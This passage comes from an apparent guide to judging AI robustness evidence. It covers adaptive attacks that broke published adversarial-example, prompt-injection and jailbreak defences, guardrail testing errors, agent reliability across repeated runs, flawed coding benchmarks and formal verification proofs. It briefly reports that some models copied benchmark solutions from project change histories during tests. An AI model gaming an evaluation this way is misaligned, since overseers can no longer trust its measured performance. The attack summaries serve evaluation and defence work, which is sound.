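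The best-known study of the problem is *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018). They examined nine defences from one year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. All nine papers claimed robustness against an attacker with full access to the network, and none offered a proof. Seven defences relied on a spoiled gradient. Athalye and his co-authors broke six of the seven completely and one partly, while staying within each paper's threat model. Used on their own, the six kept between 0% and 9% accuracy under attack, and the seventh kept 55%.

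The other two defences used adversarial training, in which developers attack the network during training and teach it to classify the altered images correctly. One kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of about 8/255. A classifier from the same paper now has 44.04% accuracy on the RobustBench leaderboard, so years of stronger attacks have lowered the measured accuracy by only about three percentage points.

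A reviewer can often spot a spoiled gradient in a paper's own tables. Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs:

- an attack that takes one step beats an attack that takes many
- an attacker who sees only the system's answers beats one with full access
- random guessing finds harmful changes that the gradient attack missed
- a much larger radius doesn't raise the success rate
- the success rate stays below 100% even with no limit on the changes

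The last sign is the easiest to interpret. An attacker with no limit on changes to the image could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a lorry, so if the model still classifies some images correctly, the attack is faulty. Passing all five checks is reassuring but not conclusive, because the list may not catch every faulty attack.

### Adaptive tests that were not adaptive enough

Researchers responded by testing their defences against adaptive attacks. Almost no new defences were tested this way in 2017, about a third were in 2018, and nearly all were by 2020, according to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020). Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues then took 13 recent defences from leading conferences and broke all of them. Most of the defences added no robustness, because accuracy under attack fell to that of the same kind of classifier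 without the defence.

Almost all of the 13 papers reported adaptive tests. A common fault was to reuse an attack that others had adapted to an earlier defence, without changing it to suit the new one. Existing techniques were enough to break the defences, but no single attack would have broken them all. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive testing, because each defence needs its own attack.

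They chose the 13 to illustrate different ideas, so the result isn't an estimate of how many published defences fail. They reported every defence they had initially selected, so they didn't pick out only the failures. A field reading "adaptive: yes" is nearly useless to a reviewer. The record should state which part of the defence the attack targeted and what the testers changed to reach it.

### Combining attacks input by input

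Suppose a classifier labels 100 unaltered images correctly. One attack makes it misclassify images 1 to 20, and another makes it misclassify images 21 to 40. Accuracy is 80% under each attack, so a paper that reported the two results separately would suggest a robust accuracy of about 80%. An attacker who can try both attacks can cause 40 errors, which reduces accuracy to 60%.

The right calculation takes the worst case for each image before averaging. Write $s_{ia} = 1$ if the classifier still answers image $i$ correctly after attack $a$, and 0 if it doesn't. Then

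$$\text{accuracy under all attacks} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_a s_{ia} \;\le\; \min_a \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_{ia}$$

A model's combined accuracy, the share of images it classifies correctly under every attack, can't exceed its accuracy under the single most successful attack. The two are equal only if that attack breaks every image that any of the others break. A reviewer can't calculate the combined accuracy from a table of averages. If two attacks each leave 80% accuracy, the combined accuracy could be anything from 60% to 80%. The attacks must also share a threat model. If one used a larger perturbation radius than the other, the combined figure describes an attacker who can use either radius.

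### Attack suites and leaderboards

Croce and Hein built a standard suite, AutoAttack, on this principle. It combines two improved versions of projected gradient descent with two other kinds of attack, one of which doesn't use the gradient. Users don't choose any settings, so they can't weaken the test with poor ones. The suite gave lower accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but two of more than 50 classifiers, and for 13 of them the drop was over 10%. Croce and Hein present it as the minimum test for a new defence, not as the strongest possible attack.

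The RobustBench leaderboard uses AutoAttack to rank classifiers. It restricts the kinds of classifier it accepts so that the standard attacks are informative. Croce and colleagues also invite outside researchers to submit adaptive attacks, because developers might otherwise tune their defences to AutoAttack. The leaderboard therefore has one column for accuracy under AutoAttack and another for the lowest accuracy anyone has found.

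In late 2020, the top classifier on RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 list had 65.87% accuracy under attack at a radius of 8/255. By April 2026, the top accuracy was 73.71%. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 categories, it was about 42.7%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counted 186 classifiers on four lists and found none from after 2024 on the two CIFAR-10 lists. Progress may have stalled, or researchers may have stopped submitting, and the dates alone don't show which.

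The two accuracy columns sometimes tell different stories. Three entries add a step called MeanSparse to a classifier that was already on the leaderboard:

| Original classifier | Before the addition | After it, under AutoAttack | After it, under an adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
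| WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 42.67% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

The step appears to add one or two points each time under the standard suite, but the gain disappears under an attack adapted to it. These figures are all upper bounds, so they don't prove that the step does harm. The difference can be larger. One entry falls from 71.28% under AutoAttack to 64.20%, and another, based on one of the 13 defences that Tramèr and his co-authors broke, from 18.50% to 7.40%.

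Some papers still use superseded figures. Bunzel, for example, ranks classifiers by the AutoAttack column and so names the 75.28% entry as the most robust, although RobustBench places it second based on the adapted attack. His main finding is that robustness comes with lower accuracy on unaltered images. The ten most robust classifiers on the main CIFAR-10 list average 93.65% on these images, 5.85 points below the best ordinary classifier. A record of accuracy under attack should always include accuracy on unaltered inputs so that the reader can see this loss.

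### Language models

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, in which users try to get a language model to produce something its developers forbid. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Against two defences that only change the text of the prompt, a benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded over 95% of the time. Together, the more than 500 participants in an online contest succeeded in every scenario, including all those where the fixed attacks had failed.

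Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand to confirm that none merely exploited a fault in the scoring. They also warn against comparing success rates across defences, because they tested each defence on the benchmarks used in its original paper. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports a similar result from an earlier study by Zhan and colleagues, in which adaptive attacks succeeded more than 50% of the time against each of eight published defences against prompt injection.

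Re-tests from 2026 show the same pattern. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared fixed attacks with adaptive ones, in which a program revises its attempts based on the defended system's responses. On a small Qwen model, the most successful fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the most successful adaptive attack 41.8%. On a Llama model the gap was 11.5 percentage points. Adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against some of the defences that did best against fixed attacks, so a low success rate on a fixed test set is a poor guide to the adaptive rate. The true rates may also be higher, because the comparison uses only the single most successful attack on each defence and doesn't count cases where only another attack succeeded. The increases are smaller than those of 2025, but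 the models, benchmarks and attackers all differ, so this doesn't show that defences have improved.

Sometimes an attack needs little adaptation to break a defence. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), a re-test of the jailbreak defence JBShield, describes how Schwinn and Geisler attacked Circuit Breakers, one of the 12 defences in the 2025 study. They modified the attack that Circuit Breakers' developers had used in three ways and reached a 100% success rate on both released models.

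At least one defence, an output filter, has held under attack. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defensive set-ups with more than 20,000 attacks, using a program that tried to extract secrets planted in an AI system and revised its strategy over hundreds of rounds. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked. The exception was the output filter, ordinary code that checks each response before the user sees it, which let nothing through in 15,000 attacks.

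That result supports only a narrow claim about leaks of planted secrets, which code can probably detect far more easily than harmful advice. The 15,000 attempts also came from one attack program, so they are one long search rather than 15,000 independent trials, and another program or a person might find a way through.

The nearest equivalent for agents is code that checks each action before the agent takes it. Several published defences, including Progent and CaMeL, work this way. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a protocol for testing them on a benchmark with 629 security cases, against an attacker who knows the policy the code enforces. When the paper appeared in June, it was not known whether these defences would keep attack success near zero under strong adaptive attack.

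### What the defence can read during the test

A test can also mislead if the defence has information it would not have in real use. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) studied guardrails, separate programs that read requests and block harmful ones before they reach the model. If the guardrail lets a harmful request through, the model may still refuse it. Papers usually report the combined result and credit it to the guardrail.

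The two kinds of refusal are easy to separate, because a guardrail that blocks a request returns a fixed message and the model never answers. Zhang and his co-authors counted both for one text-reading guardrail in front of two models, with 100 harmful requests in each condition:

| What the guardrail read | Blocked by the guardrail | Refused by the model | Guardrail's share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
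| Only a placeholder, because the request was in an image | 0 | All the refusals | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

In a real attack, the attacker sends only the disguised version of a request, so the guardrail never receives the plain one. But the benchmark stores the plain request, and a tester can give it to the guardrail by mistake. The reference code for one defence holds the prompt in a single field, which doesn't show whether the text is what the attacker sent or what the benchmark recorded. Four other sets of released testing code had the same weakness. Someone who copied the code exactly would reproduce the error without noticing.

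A defence's published benefit can depend heavily on whether it was given the plain request or the text the attacker sent. For one defence, which re-checks the model's answers, the largest measured benefit was a 63-point fall in attack success when it was given the plain request. When it was given the attacker's text, the fall was 3 points and not statistically significant.

The shares measure which component refused, not how much harm the guardrail prevented. A system may be safe even if its guardrail blocks nothing, because the model refuses everything. Zhang and colleagues report results for a model that refused less often. When the request was in an image, attacks succeeded 60% of the time without a guardrail and about as often with either of two text-only guardrails. A guardrail that could read images cut the rate to 2%. To evaluate a guardrail, a reviewer therefore needs the results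 with and without it, and a statement of which inputs it read.

### Whether anyone can repeat the test

Re-tests depend on working code. For their benchmark *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) identified 211 varied papers on defences for image classifiers that had published code. They could get the defences from only 46 (22%) to run. Most failures had ordinary causes, such as outdated software libraries or missing instructions, and the researchers gave up after a few hours on each. They stress that they are not calling the other papers wrong. With more time or help from the original authors, they could probably have got more of the defences to run.

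Other researchers can't attack a defence they can't run, so its published accuracy remains the figure its developers reported. Its record should note whether the code and the trained model are available and whether anyone outside the original team has run them. This also matters when a review combines studies, because a defence that nobody has attacked can look more robust than one that many people have attacked.

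### Attackers with a limited budget

Developers sometimes object that these tests assume an attacker with unlimited time and computing power, which few systems will ever face. A shop's chatbot, for example, mostly has to handle customers who misuse it out of boredom. Nasr and colleagues reply that they were testing whether a defence works, not how much time and computing power it takes to break. They add that a defence that can be broken in a day on a cluster of ordinary processors lacks the kind of security that cryptography provides.

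This is a good reply to a paper that claims robustness without any limits, but not every claim has to cover an unlimited attacker. "At most 5% of test cases fail against an attacker who sees only the system's answers and makes 100 attempts per case" is a valid claim, and it may be all that the shop needs. The paper has to state the budget and avoid calling the system robust in general. The 2025 results contradict such a claim only if the attacks succeeded within that budget.

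A budget limits how much an attacker can do but not what they know, since even someone with no money can read the paper that describes the defence. Testers should therefore design the best attack they can for the stated budget, rather than run a weak attack and report its running time as the budget.

The unit of the budget matters too. If a single attempt succeeds 5% of the time and attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 20 attempts has about a 64% chance ($1 - 0.95^{20}$) of succeeding at least once. In the test with planted secrets, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 leaked all of their secrets within 10 rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took longer but also leaked all of its secrets, so stopping the test after 10 rounds would have made it look safer than it was.

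### Fields to record

The evidence record for an attack test needs six more fields. The last column shows their values for the invented email filter, which its developers tested with five published templates.

| Field | What to write down | Entry for the email filter |
|---|---|---|
| Access | What the attacker could see and change, and what the defence could read | Attackers had no access to the filter; the filter read each email as sent |
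| Budget | Attempts per case, computing time, money or hours of work | One attempt for each of 500 emails |
| Adaptation | What the testers changed to suit this defence | Nothing |
| Who attacked | Developers, outsiders or paid specialists, and any reward for success | The filter's developers |
| Success criterion | What counted as a success, who or what judged it, and whether the rate is per attempt or per case | The email got past the filter; nobody checked whether the assistant then obeyed it |
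| Date | When the test took place, and the latest re-test found | Month of the original test; no re-test found |

The date of an attack result matters more than the date of most measurements, because the system's measured robustness can only fall as people find better attacks, even if the system never changes.

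## Robustness measured under ordinary variation

Most changes in an AI system's inputs happen without anyone choosing them. For example, cameras shake, hospitals order different blood tests, and customers phrase the same request in different ways. A test of ordinary variation estimates the average failure rate over a population of cases, so readers can interpret the result only if they know which population was used.

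| Test | What varies | What the tester counts | What the result speaks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise and blur | The strength of an artificial fault in each input | The loss of performance compared with clean inputs | Similar inputs with that fault at that strength |
| New site or population | The place, period or group that the data come from | Errors on the new data | Those sites and groups, in that period |
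| Reworded prompts | The wording of a fixed request | Requests handled correctly, on average and in every wording | Wordings produced in the same way |
| Repeated runs | Only chance events in the system and its surroundings | Successful runs, and tasks that succeed in every run | Further runs of the same tasks in the same set-up |

### Noise and blur

*On Assessing ML Model Robustness* (Awadid and Robert) describes the procedure of Confiance.ai, a French research programme on AI for safety-critical systems. An engineer first states the largest acceptable loss of performance at a given strength of disturbance. A tool then adds the disturbance to the test data, and the engineer compares the model's performance on the altered and original data. If the loss is slightly too large, the engineer can weaken the disturbance until the model passes.

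Weakening the disturbance shows how much the model can tolerate, but it changes the claim. Suppose a model is required to lose no more than 2 points of accuracy at noise level 5, but it stays within that limit only at level 3. The evidence record should include both the failure at level 5 and the success at level 3.

The programme's tools imitate physical faults with artificial disturbances, using Gaussian noise for electrical interference, blur for a vibrating camera, and missing lines of pixels for a failing sensor. Tests on altered images can't check whether these disturbances resemble the real faults, so the resemblance is an assumption. The programme tried its procedure on industrial tasks such as inspecting welds, but the results are confidential, so an outside reviewer has no measured claim to record.

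### New sites and populations

External validation tests a system on data from places or people that played no part in building it. The systematic review *Radiology artificial intelligence* could compare internal and external results in 77 studies. Performance fell by an average of 6% on external data, ranging from a 4% gain to a 44% loss. Most of the review's externally validated studies date from 2018 and 2019, so the average is a poor guide to current systems.

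A model tested on new patients can hold steady on one measure and fall on another. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* describes how a model by Harper and colleagues performed on a new group of older trauma patients. Its sensitivity, the share of true cases it detected, went from 85% to 86%. Its specificity, the share of patients without the condition whom it correctly cleared, fell from 94% to 70%. Reporting only sensitivity would have hidden the extra false alarms.

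Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), for example, tested version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Every 15 minutes, the model gives each hospital patient a score from 0 to 100 for the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers followed 227,091 hospital visits and stays at four US health systems after the model went into use. They measured its performance by the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than one without, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

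| Result | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites of its own, so the model's ability to rank patients carried over fairly well, but the alert threshold did not. With Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases.

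The exclusions also affect the result. Epic advises against using scores from a patient's first hour if there is no complete blood count, so Wong and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis before they had a usable score. At Michigan, this left 69.9% of cases, so catching 60% of those means catching about 42% of the cases before this exclusion.

All four health systems had tuned the model on their own past patients, so the study doesn't show how an untuned copy performs. The definition of sepsis required doctors to have ordered cultures and antibiotics. The model's alerts could have prompted some of these orders and made the model look more accurate, though recorded sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels. The study covered a large number of encounters (227,091) but only four health systems, which is a small sample for judging how results vary across hundreds of hospitals.

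The results here also depend on which version was tested. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled outside tests of version 1 and found an AUROC of 0.65, whereas Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83. According to Wong and colleagues, more than 100 organisations were still using version 1 in August 2025, so the better results for version 2 don't apply to them.

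Results also depend on the unit researchers count. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, ran an untuned copy of version 2 on 31,951 hospitalisations near Boston. The AUROC was 0.86 when they counted each hospitalisation once, using its highest relevant score, and 0.62 when they counted each hourly prediction of whether sepsis would follow within the next eight hours. False alerts per true alert rose from about 6 to 24.

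Part of the gap comes from how the first method chooses scores. For patients with sepsis, it ignores false alarms that came too early. Patients without sepsis usually go home sooner, which leaves less time for false alarms. The hourly figure is closer to what a nurse needs when an alert appears, but it depends on the choice of an eight-hour window.

### Reworded prompts

To test robustness to wording, researchers write several versions of each request and check whether the system handles them all correctly. Suppose two chatbots each answer 100 questions in five wordings, and both get 80% of the 500 answers right. The first answers 80 questions correctly in every wording and the remaining 20 in none. The second answers every question correctly in four of the five wordings. Only the second chatbot's accuracy depends on the wording. A paper should therefore report the share of questions answered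 correctly in every wording, which is 80% for the first chatbot and 0% for the second.

The 500 answers are also not independent trials, because different wordings of a question tend to succeed or fail together. The result applies to wordings like those in the test. If a language model wrote them all in tidy English, the result is weak evidence about questions that customers type in a hurry on a phone.

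### Repeated runs of the same task

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so an agent can complete a task once and fail the next time. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, measured this on 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim. Each model attempted every task 20 times. A second program played a customer, and the test reset all records before each attempt so one attempt couldn't affect another. An attempt passed only if the final records were right and nothing else had changed.

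Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.50% of runs, but it completed only 47.53% of tasks in all 20 runs. For Kimi-K3, an open-weight model, the figures were 57.37% and 17.60%. Qwen3.8-27B completed 89.35% of tasks at least once and 10.93% every time. The relevant figure is the share completed at least once for someone who can check each result and try again, and the share completed every time for anyone else.

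The usual measure of consistency is written pass^k. *BC-Bench* (2026), a test of coding agents, uses this formula for a task with $c$ successes in $n$ runs:

$$\text{pass}^k = \text{average over tasks of } \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the probability that $k$ runs picked at random from the $n$ all succeeded. When $k = n$, it is 1 if every run of the task succeeded and 0 otherwise.

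The average success rate doesn't determine pass^k. If Claude Opus 5 had the same 66.5% chance of success on every task and its runs were independent, it would complete about 0.03% of tasks 20 times in a row ($0.665^{20}$). The real figure is far higher because its failures were concentrated in some of the tasks. Claude Opus 5 never failed on nearly half of the tasks and succeeded in about 36% of runs on the rest. Kimi-K3 never failed on 18% of the tasks and succeeded in about 48% of runs on the rest, so its failures were spread over many more tasks.

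Clustering also affects the margin of error. Each model had 10,140 runs, and treating them as independent would give Claude Opus 5 a standard error of about 0.5 percentage points. Li and colleagues instead resampled whole tasks, keeping the 20 runs of each together, and got 1.91 percentage points. This larger error accounts for how the score might vary with other tasks of the same kind. *BC-Bench* resamples the scores of five complete runs, so its interval covers only the variation between repeated runs on a fixed set of tasks. The simulated customers in the business tasks were cooperative and never changed their minds, and neither kind of interval accounts for less helpful customers.

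Several smaller studies show how misleading a single run can be. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) repeated benchmark tasks for which one earlier run was on record. Of 24 tasks that an agent passed at least once in five repeats, it passed only 12 every time. Results tended to get worse on tasks with a recorded success and better on tasks with a recorded failure, so the average barely changed and hid the instability. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026), which tests how well AI systems diagnose the causes of software faults, one system scored 62%, 69% and 76% in three passes over the same cases. A rival that scored 70% could have looked better or worse depending on the pass. A stronger model varied much less. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), coding agents' scores fell by a factor of two to three when they had to succeed in all three runs instead of at least one.

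The tester also has to decide what must stay the same. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) examined 1,140 runs and found that final answers matched word for word less than 5% of the time, even when the agent had called the same tools in the same order. Exact wording is therefore a poor test of consistency. The stability of the tool-call sequence was more informative, as agents were correct 90.2% of the time where sequences were most stable and 61.2% where they were least stable. But an agent can make the same mistake every time, so the tester still has to check the outcome.

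When two systems attempt the same tasks, researchers should compare them task by task. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) does this with McNemar's test, which depends only on the tasks that one system completes every time and the other doesn't.

### The success rate a user needs

A system that succeeds in 95% of independent runs completes ten in a row with probability $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. But if the system always succeeds on 95% of tasks and always fails on the other 5%, repeated runs of the same task are not independent, and its chance of completing one randomly chosen task ten times in a row is 95%. Its chance of completing ten different, randomly chosen tasks is still about 60%. A company automating one routine job therefore needs a different figure from one automating a chain of ten jobs.

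The required success rate also affects which tasks a system counts as handling. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the research organisation METR orders tasks, mostly in software, by how long they take a human expert. It runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve for the probability of success at each task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that probability is 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it is 80%.

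In May 2026, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The 80% horizon was only a little over three hours, according to a secondary report, Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon*. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% shortened the horizon by a factor of about five.

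Higher requirements would shorten them much further. METR's curve has the form

$$P(\text{success at length } t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^b}$$

where $h$ is the 50% horizon and $b$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With 16 hours at 50% and 3 hours at 80%, $b$ is about 0.83, and the same curve reaches 99% at tasks of about four minutes. That is an extrapolation and not a measurement. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

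A 50% horizon describes average success across tasks of that length, and a model's success rate on individual tasks can be far from 50%. METR found that, on tasks close to GPT-5's horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### When nothing fails

A test without a single failure doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the probability that all $n$ succeed is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which such a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

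$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a proposed method for deciding whether to deploy AI systems, lists the number of clean trials needed for three limits:

| Clean trials | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 29 | 0.10 |
| 299 | 0.01 |
| 2,995 | 0.001 |

For large $n$ the limit is close to $3/n$, so lowering it tenfold takes about ten times as many trials. A single failure in 29 trials raises the upper limit from about 0.10 to 0.15, and a tester would need 46 trials in total, with no further failures, to get back to 0.10.

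The formula assumes that trials are independent and come from the conditions of use. Suppose 2,995 clean runs consist of 599 tasks run five times each. If every task either always succeeds or always fails, the repeats add no information. There are then only 599 independent results, and the limit is 0.005, five times the limit for 2,995 independent results.

A test that omits some ordinary conditions can miss a high failure rate. Suppose a delivery robot completes 299 daylight trips without a failure, but 20% of its trips in deployment will be at night. The test supports an upper limit of 0.01 on the failure rate for daylight trips only. The robot might fail on every night trip, so its overall failure rate could be as high as $0.8 \times 0.01 + 0.2 \times 1 = 0.208$. Testing more daylight trips would hardly lower this figure.

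Testers must also fix the number of trials in advance. Someone who starts again after each failure will eventually get 29 clean trials in a row from almost any system. Testers may restart after a repair, because the repaired system is a new version, but the earlier failures still belong in the old version's record.

### Faults in the measuring instrument

The arithmetic so far assumes that the test identifies success and failure correctly. OpenAI's audits of two coding benchmarks show that this can be far from true. Both benchmarks give a model a problem from a real software project and run hidden tests on the code it writes. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of that benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because one of OpenAI's models often failed on them. The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of them, about 82 problems. Because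 the sample was chosen for difficulty, that percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, but at least 16% of all 500 problems are faulty.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited that benchmark too and withdrew the recommendation. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of 731 tasks for closer study. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, marked 200 tasks (27.4% of the 731) as broken. Software engineers, five to a task, marked 249 (34.1%) as broken.

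Some faulty hidden tests fail correct work because they require details that the instructions never mention, while others pass incomplete work because they check too little. The best models had passed 80.3% of tasks, or about 587, but only 531 tasks were sound by the lower count of faults. A model with that score must have passed at least 56 broken tasks, or at least 105 by the engineers' count. Removing the broken tasks could raise or lower a model's score, and a reviewer can't tell which without results for each task.

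Test data that a model saw in training cause a different error, because the model may remember the answers. OpenAI found signs of this in SWE-bench Verified, whose problems come from public projects. Answers can also leak during the test itself. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro after some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories. Either problem can distort the results of a study of distribution shift. If a model remembers the original test items but not the new ones, its score will drop even if the new data are no harder, and the researchers may attribute the drop to the shift.

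Many tests use a language model as the grader. Suppose a system fails in 2% of cases, and the grader catches 90% of the failures but also marks 3% of good answers as failures. The reported failure rate is $0.02 \times 0.9 + 0.98 \times 0.03$, or about 4.7%, and most of the reported failures are false. A lenient grader makes the reported rate too low. If it misses half of all failures, 299 trials with no reported failures support an upper limit on the failure rate of about 2% instead of 1%.

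A grader's passing and failing verdicts may also differ in reliability, so people should check a sample of each. Li and colleagues had two language models judge whether 19,390 replies from their simulated customers stuck to the facts of the task. Two people reviewed 120 of them and mostly agreed with the models' approvals, but agreed much less often with their objections.

### Recomputing a result

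A reviewer can catch some errors by recomputing results from the published numbers. At Michigan, the sepsis model had a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.83, and 4.1% of encounters involved sepsis. The share of flagged patients who developed sepsis should then be

$$\frac{0.60 \times 0.041}{0.60 \times 0.041 + 0.17 \times 0.959} \approx 0.13$$

which matches the published table. Another figure doesn't match. The text gives 221,695 encounters without sepsis, but the table's four columns add up to 219,690, and only the second number gives the right total when added to the 7,401 with sepsis. The first is probably a slip, and it doesn't affect the accuracy figures. Tuttle and colleagues likewise give 25,760 patients in their text and 26,217 in a table.

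Published totals are often not enough to check a reported result. Qin and Tong (2026), in *What Does an Evaluation License?*, tried to reconstruct past results for 124 evaluations in Inspect Evals, a public collection of AI tests. The necessary evidence was missing for 110 of them. Some lacked the original outputs needed for a comparison, and others lacked the grader's decisions. The code was often available, but rerunning it produces new results and can't confirm the old ones.

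Reviewers also need the exact scoring rules. In a separate set of 217 cases, Qin and Tong changed one grading rule while keeping every prediction the same, and an estimated effect of about −40 percentage points became zero.

### Fields to record

These fields supplement the evidence record for any test of ordinary variation. The last column shows the entries for the four-site study of the sepsis model.

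| Field | What to write down | Entry for the sepsis model |
|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | What changed, and how the testers obtained or created the change | Patients in routine care at four US health systems, 2023–2025 |
| Tuning | Any adjustment to the test conditions beforehand | Each site tuned the model on its own past patients |
| Unit | What counts as one case | One hospital visit or stay |
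| Independent cases and repeats | Numbers of sites, cases and runs per case | 4 health systems; 227,091 encounters, 7,401 with sepsis; a new score every 15 minutes |
| Exclusions | Cases left out, and why | 9.8–30.1% of sepsis cases, for lack of an early blood count |
| Required level | The success rate or threshold behind the headline figure | Alert threshold set at each site to catch 60% of cases |
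| Grader | Who or what decided the outcome, and any check on it | Automatic criteria based on medical records, which agree imperfectly with doctors' reviews |
| Interval | Which source of chance the margin of error covers | The choice of encounters within each site, not the choice of sites |
| Earlier exposure | Whether the system saw the test data in training | Tuning used past records; test data came after the model went into use |
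| Records | Whether outsiders can recompute the result | Partly, from published tables; one total in the text disagrees with them |

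## What a proof of robustness establishes

Tests can't cover every change in a large perturbation set, but a proof can. It does this for one network, one input, one set of changes and one property. For a classifier, the theorem usually has this form:

$$m(x+\delta) > 0 \quad \text{for every } \delta \in \Delta$$

Here $x$ is the original input, $\delta$ is a change to it and $\Delta$ is the perturbation set. The margin $m$ is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, so the classifier is right as long as the margin is positive. A proof for one photograph of a frog and changes of up to 2 brightness steps doesn't cover other photographs or changes of 3 steps.

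The property can be something other than a correct label. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest between verifiers. One of the contest's test sets uses networks that tell aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. In another, the property is that a network's estimate of an aircraft part's remaining life stays within an expected range.

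A valid proof of robustness can still be useless if attackers make changes outside the perturbation set it covers. Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, trace the typical failure of robustness certificates to the choice of this set. For example, rotating a photograph slightly can change many pixels by far more than 8 steps.

### Proved, refuted or undecided

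A verifier can return one of three answers. "Proved" means it has shown that no change in the set breaks the property. "Refuted" means it has found a change that breaks the property, called a counterexample. "Undecided" means it has done neither, because it ran out of time or its method was too coarse. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but trusting a proof requires trusting the verifier, which may have bugs.

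A sound verifier never proves a false claim. It is also complete if it settles every case given enough time. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) calls sound but incomplete methods "conservative" because they may decline to certify an input even when no harmful change exists. With a time limit, even a complete verifier can leave cases undecided.

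The competition awards 10 points for a correct proof or refutation and none for an undecided case, and it deducts 150 for a wrong answer. Despite this penalty, at least one entrant, SobolBox, is unsound. It searches for a network's highest and lowest outputs and reports that a property holds if the outputs it finds satisfy that property. Its developer calls such results high-confidence but unsound, and the organisers penalised two of its answers on a set of 21 tests. A reviewer should class SobolBox's "proofs" as measured claims, because the search may have missed an output that violates the property.

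### Interval bounds on a small network

The simplest way to get a proof is interval bound propagation. The verifier passes a range of values through the network, layer by layer, and keeps each range wide enough to contain every value that could occur.

Take a network with two inputs, $x_1 = 1.0$ and $x_2 = 0.5$, two hidden units and a margin:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1), \qquad m = 2h_1 - h_2 + 0.2$$

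ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. On the original input, both hidden units equal 0.5, so the margin is 0.7.

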